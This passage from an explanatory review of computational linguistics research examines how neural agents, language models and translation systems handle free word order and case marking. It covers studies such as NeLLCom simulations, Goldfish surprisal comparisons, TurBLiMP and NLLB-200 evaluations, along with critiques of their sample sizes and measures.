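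However, the correlation of 0.73 for groups of 20 is based on only ten groups, compared with 100 pairs. With ten data points, its approximate 95% interval is 0.2 to 0.9, which includes the value for pairs. The steady rise across the four group sizes makes a real effect more plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

### Marking only some nouns

Many languages mark an object only when it might be mistaken for the subject, which is called differential case marking. Spanish has *Pepe ve la película* ("Pepe sees the film") but *Pepe ve a la actriz* ("Pepe sees the actress"), with *a* before the human object. In human experiments, Fedzechkina, Jaeger and Newport found in 2012 that such marking could emerge during learning alone. In 2020, with more than 300 participants, Kenny Smith and Jennifer Culbertson didn't replicate this, but they did find the effect when people used the language to communicate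 with a simple chatbot.

*Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) tested the two explanations on networks that had no information about films or actresses. In the object-marking languages, ten participants could be either subject or object, and another ten could only be objects. With eight actions, this gave 1,520 meanings. A marker was useful when both participants could fill either role, but unnecessary when one could only be the object. A third language reversed the pattern and marked subjects. The researchers trained 50 pairs of agents on each language.

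Learning alone again produced no effect. After communication, agents used fewer markers overall but kept significantly more of them in the ambiguous sentences. The coefficients for the three languages were 0.25, 0.49 and 0.70. If these are log odds, as is usual in such models, the odds of a marker were about 1.3, 1.6 and 2 times as high when the roles were ambiguous.

The result supports Smith and Culbertson's view that communication matters, and it doesn't require any prior idea of what is animate. But the people in their experiment became clearer by adding markers, whereas the agents relied more on word order. The researchers had to start with 60–67% marking, because agents that started with 50% tended to drop markers altogether. After communication, 21–25% of the agents' sentences broke the rules of the grammar, and the researchers left these out of the analysis.

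### How much communication can explain

All the NeLLCom languages are tiny. The one for the order/case trade-off has 19 words, including the marker, and no pronouns, relative clauses or verb agreement. Real languages can use verb agreement to show who did what, which gives their speakers a way to avoid ambiguity that these agents lack. Fedzechkina and colleagues expect languages such as Abkhaz, which has very free word order but no case marking, to rely on other clues like agreement.

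The simulations use small, single-layer recurrent networks. Other designs might develop different languages, since White and Cotterell found clearer word-order preferences in Transformers than in recurrent networks.

Communication alone does not produce every pattern common in human languages. Speakers tend to choose word orders that keep grammatically linked words close together. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026), Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues, including Bisazza, looked for this tendency in NeLLCom agents. With the full set of meanings, the agents settled on one dominant order instead. With a reduced set, they put short phrases before long ones, which brings linked words closer only if the verb comes first. The agents consistently preferred short distances only when the researchers rewarded the listener for interpreting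 the sentence as it unfolded.

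## Later tests on language models and large translation systems

In the 2021 translation study, free order and case endings made a language harder to translate from when data were scarce, but only in altered versions of English. Researchers have since trained language models on other artificial languages, compared models of real languages and analysed the scores of large translation systems. Few of these experiments vary how free the word order is, so most are only indirect evidence about the 2021 result.

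### Artificial languages with a fixed order

The 64 languages that White and Cotterell built in 2021 became the starting point for much of this work. Their Transformers did about equally well on SOV, the most common order among the world's languages, and on OVS, one of the rarest. But all 64 languages have a fixed order and mark their subjects and objects, so the experiment doesn't test free order.

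The result also depends on the length of the test sentences. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) built 96 similar languages and tested models on longer sentences than those used in training. Word orders common in human languages tended to be easier for the models, but this pattern was weaker when the test sentences were as short as the training sentences.

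### Ten languages with rearranged words

Mayer Martins and colleagues started from real text. They trained small Transformers on 650,000 Europarl sentences in each of ten languages. Linguists usually class five of these as fixed-order (English, Danish, Swedish, French and Portuguese) and five as free-order (Czech, Latvian, Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish). A single number, *θ*, controlled how much the researchers disturbed the word order. The probability of a rearrangement *π* is

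$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi)}}{Z}$$

where *d* is the number of swaps between neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. It takes two swaps to turn "robot the paints cat the" back into "the robot paints the cat", so at *θ* = 1 this version is e⁻², or about 0.14, times as likely as the original. At *θ* = 0 all orders are equally likely, and strongly negative values reverse the sentence.

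The researchers drew one rearrangement for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length. The resulting order is strange, but it isn't free like the random order of 2021, which varied from sentence to sentence and kept phrases whole.

Fixed rearrangements are useful because even a perfect model can't predict a random choice. Six equally likely orders would add as much as log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of surprisal to every clause. A fixed rearrangement adds almost no information to the text, so any rise in surprisal reflects the model's difficulty in learning it. Some of that difficulty may come from predicting left to right, because the rearrangement depends on the sentence's length, which the model doesn't have until the end.

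Surprisal rose with disorder in all ten languages and was highest around *θ* = 0. Reversal had little effect, with mirror-image versions differing by only about 6% of the rise at full disorder. Disorder did not affect free-order languages significantly more or less than fixed-order ones (p = 0.55), but with five languages in each group, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. There is also little reason to expect Czech to be less affected by this kind of scrambling, because Czech grammar allows whole phrases to move but doesn't allow a preposition to be separated from its noun.

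The same problem affects tests that scramble sentences only after training. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word per sentence and had two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, predict it. When the researchers shuffled all the words, accuracy fell almost to zero in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. This happened in Russian despite its word endings, but a random shuffle of a long sentence rarely produces acceptable Russian.

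Results also depend on whether the experimenter shuffles whole words or pieces of words. Language models split many words into pieces, so Czech *maluje* ("paints") might become *ma* and *luje*. Several earlier experiments shuffled these pieces, which breaks up words as well as changing their order. When Mayer Martins and colleagues fully shuffled the pieces, surprisal was higher than when they fully shuffled whole words, and the increase was much larger in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, which are the five free-order languages in the sample. Words in these languages tend to have more pieces (1.43 on average in Finnish, against 1.11 in English), so shuffling the pieces does more damage. An experimenter could easily mistake this damage for a greater dependence on word order.

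The free-order languages also had higher surprisal in their original order. This may not support the 2021 finding, because surprisal was averaged per word piece and languages use different numbers of pieces. The Finnish sentences average 23.2 pieces and the French ones 28.1, so Finnish would have about a fifth more surprisal per piece even if both carried the same information per sentence.

Vocabulary statistics predicted the differences between languages better than the labels "free" and "fixed" did. One such statistic is the share of a text made up by its 100 most common words, which is 55.4% for English and 33.5% for Finnish. The researchers used several such statistics, along with sentence length and word length, to predict each language's surprisal from the other nine, and explained 97% of the variance.

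That figure is high partly because all the languages have similarly shaped curves, which makes much of the variance easy to predict. The free/fixed label alone explained 94%, and even characters per word piece, included as an uninformative comparison, explained 85%. At a given level of disorder, the vocabulary statistics explained 79% on average, the label 65% and characters per piece about zero. The vocabulary statistics therefore add something, but they are not independent of grammar. Case endings create many rare word forms, and word coverage divides the ten languages into the same two groups as the label.

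### The same design on artificial and real languages

Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) compared artificial and real languages directly in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*. They generated 192 artificial languages by combining the six orders of subject, object and verb with 32 settings for the order inside and between phrases. Each language had case markers and again had a fixed order.

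The settings concern the head of a phrase, which is its main word, such as the noun in "old house" or the preposition in "in Paris", and the head's dependents, which are the words that belong to it. Transformers trained on the artificial languages did better when dependents came before heads. With 10 MB of training text, SVO was the hardest of the six basic orders.

For real languages, they used Goldfish, a set of models each trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 MB of text in a single language. They tested the models on translations of the same sentences and divided the total surprisal by the number of characters in the English version. Unlike surprisal per word piece, this measure doesn't depend on how many pieces the text is split into. The table gives the median for each group, and lower is better.

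| Basic order | Languages | 5 MB | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 32 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| SOV | 22 | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| VSO | 3 | 2.20 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.42 |
| No dominant order | 11 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

SVO was the hardest order in the artificial languages and the easiest in the real ones. Arzt and colleagues conclude that the preferences seen in practice come from the training data rather than the network's design. However, the contrast is partly due to the amount of training data. At 10 MB the real SVO and SOV languages were almost equally difficult, and nobody trained the artificial-language models on 1 GB.

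The researchers suspect that the SVO advantage comes from better text, since well-resourced languages are mostly SVO, but they did not measure text quality directly. The gap between SVO and SOV languages grew with more data. Controlling for the complexity of word forms, the resources available for each language and the share of text from web crawls reduced that growth by only about 20%.

The last row of the table matters most for the 2021 finding. Languages with no dominant order were level with SVO languages at 5 MB and almost level at 1 GB, whereas they should have done worse at 5 MB and then caught up if free order were a handicap when data are scarce. The 5 MB size suits the comparison because it holds roughly 30,000 English sentences of Europarl length, which is between the two smaller sample sizes used in 2021.

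But the 11 languages are a poor sample of free-order case-marking languages. They are Afrikaans, Armenian, Dutch, Esperanto, Galician, Georgian, German, Greek, Hungarian, Italian and Lithuanian. Dutch and Italian nouns have no case endings, and German word order depends partly on whether a clause is main or subordinate. The group leaves out Russian, Czech and Finnish, which count as SVO, and Tamil, which counts as SOV even though its word order is among the freest that Futrell and colleagues measured. Arzt and colleagues warn that such labels hide much of the variation within a language.

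The 11 languages are also relatively well resourced. On the study's resource scale from 0 to 5, they average about 3.1, compared with 3.35 for the SVO languages and 2.24 for the SOV languages. If better resources explain the SVO advantage, they could also be hiding a disadvantage of free order.

Finally, these models predicted text rather than translating it, and a model can often predict the next word without identifying the subject. Even in the 2021 study, free order made only a small difference on ordinary text. A difference that small could go undetected in a comparison of 11 languages with 32 others.

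### Turkish endings in six orders

A more specific test checks whether a model still handles case endings correctly when the words around them move. *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, including Bisazza, 2025) does this for Turkish using minimal pairs, each made up of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence that differ in one detail. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For example, the Turkish verb for "trust" requires the ending in *zevkine* ("taste") rather than the usual object ending in *zevkini*.

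The researchers put pairs like this into all six orders of subject, object and verb, and asked 30 native speakers to rate sentences from 1 to 7. The table gives the results for verbs with one object and shows how common each order is in Turkish. EuroLLM is a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, and BERTurk is a much smaller model trained only on Turkish. A larger gap means a clearer preference for the correct ending. The gaps are measured in standardised ratings for people and in log probability for models, so they are comparable only within a row.

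| | SOV | SVO | OSV | OVS | VSO | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in speech (%) | 48.0 | 25.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Share in writing (%) | 59.5 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Gap for native speakers | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.81 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| Gap for EuroLLM | 5.24 | 3.40 | 2.77 | 4.39 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| Gap for BERTurk | 13.41 | 10.24 | 11.92 | 13.44 | 7.87 | 10.16 |

Between SOV and the order with the smallest gap, the preference for the correct ending shrank by 15% for people, 54% for EuroLLM and 41% for BERTurk. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because ratings can't go above 7 while log probabilities have no such ceiling. On average, both models still favoured the correct ending in every order.

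Familiarity probably explains part of the pattern. Both models did well on OVS, the second most common order in written Turkish. But both had their smallest gap in VSO, even though it is more common in writing than OSV or VOS. With verbs that take two objects, both models and people had their smallest gap in VOS.

Turkish speakers use some word orders so rarely that even a large body of text contains few examples. This can make real free word order difficult to learn in a way that the 2021 experiments did not test, because their six orders were equally common.

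The Turkish results also show how much text a model needs to learn the endings. On the main test for verbs with one object, Goldfish models trained on 5 MB of text scored 56.1% and those trained on 10 MB scored 50.6% (guessing gives 50%). Models trained on 100 MB scored 87.9% and those trained on 1,000 MB scored 98.3%, but these models were also bigger. The results are consistent with the 2021 finding that case marking takes a lot of data to learn. They don't show that Turkish takes more data than a fixed-order language, because there is no matching test of one. Basar and Bisazza (2026) add that an uneven distribution of morphemes (roots and endings) in such a Turkish benchmark may significantly influence its scores.

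### Large translation systems

Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) returned to translation in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, this time with systems that had already learned many languages from very large amounts of text. They tested NLLB-200, a translation network for 202 languages, and Tower+, a language model with additional training in translation. They scored the output with chrF++, which counts matching sequences of characters as well as words, so a word with the wrong ending still gets some credit.

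They first translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200. Scores tended to be lower for target languages in which the subject precedes the object less consistently. This result is the closest to the 2021 question, but it is a simple correlation that doesn't account for differences in training data.

The regressions do allow for such differences. They cover 364 language pairs, from seven source languages into 52 target languages, and account for the source language, the amount of web text in the target language, shared script, language family and variety of word forms. But the researchers measured word order by head-finality, the tendency to place heads after their dependents. A one-standard-deviation increase in head-finality was associated with a score about 2.58 points lower for NLLB-200 and 3.14 points lower for Tower+.

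Head-finality does not measure how free a language's word order is. Arzt and colleagues give English and Russian the same values for basic order and head position, although Russian order is much freer. The same problem weakens Hirak and colleagues' conclusion that languages with "flexible word order" benefit more from a wider search for translations, because their regression also used head-finality. When the system in their experiment kept seven candidate translations at each step instead of one, the probability the model gave to its output rose more for head-final languages than for others, but translation quality did not improve significantly more.

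The 364 language pairs also overstate the sample size. Each target language appears seven times, once for every source language, so the pairs contain at most 52 different values of head-finality. If the regression treats the pairs as independent, as it appears to, its p-values are too small.

The largest difference from the 2021 study is that it varied only the source language, while these results concern the language a system produces. Translations into a free-order language are harder to score, because a correct translation may order its words differently from the single reference translation. The lower scores could therefore be partly due to the scoring method, and they are little evidence of how well a system handles free order in its input.

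### Control and realism

White and Cotterell argue that research on inductive bias will probably need artificial languages, partly because there are too few real languages to separate the effects of their many differences. For example, Arzt and colleagues compared 68 real languages and used several controls, but the cause of the SVO advantage remains uncertain.

Critics of testing on artificial languages reply that a feature may have a different effect in a real language. Generated sentences have grammar but no meaning, so the object of "eat" is as likely to be "bridge" as "bread". Arzt and colleagues found that this changes which parts of a sentence are hard to predict. In their artificial languages, subjects were the easiest to predict and verbs the hardest, while in real languages the reverse was true. Meaning may be particularly helpful in free-order languages, where position gives less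 information about who did what, so a test without meaning could exaggerate how much harder free order makes a language to learn.

The artificial results are still relevant, because a network may have a real bias that better text or clues from meaning outweigh, and a comparison of real languages could miss it. But these results aren't enough on their own to predict which real languages a system will handle badly.

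Altering real text keeps its meaning but gives researchers less control. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, used this method to study combinations that are rare in human languages, such as English with its prepositions moved after the noun. Models often learned these versions more slowly but reached similar final scores on some measures. The slower learning could be partly due to errors in the text, since people who checked the English version with verbs and objects swapped found that only about 74% of the program's swaps were correct. The researchers altered both English, where heads mostly come first, and Japanese, where they come last, so that a general preference for one direction would not distort the results. A preference for heads first would put a network at a disadvantage on the altered English but at an advantage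 on the altered Japanese.
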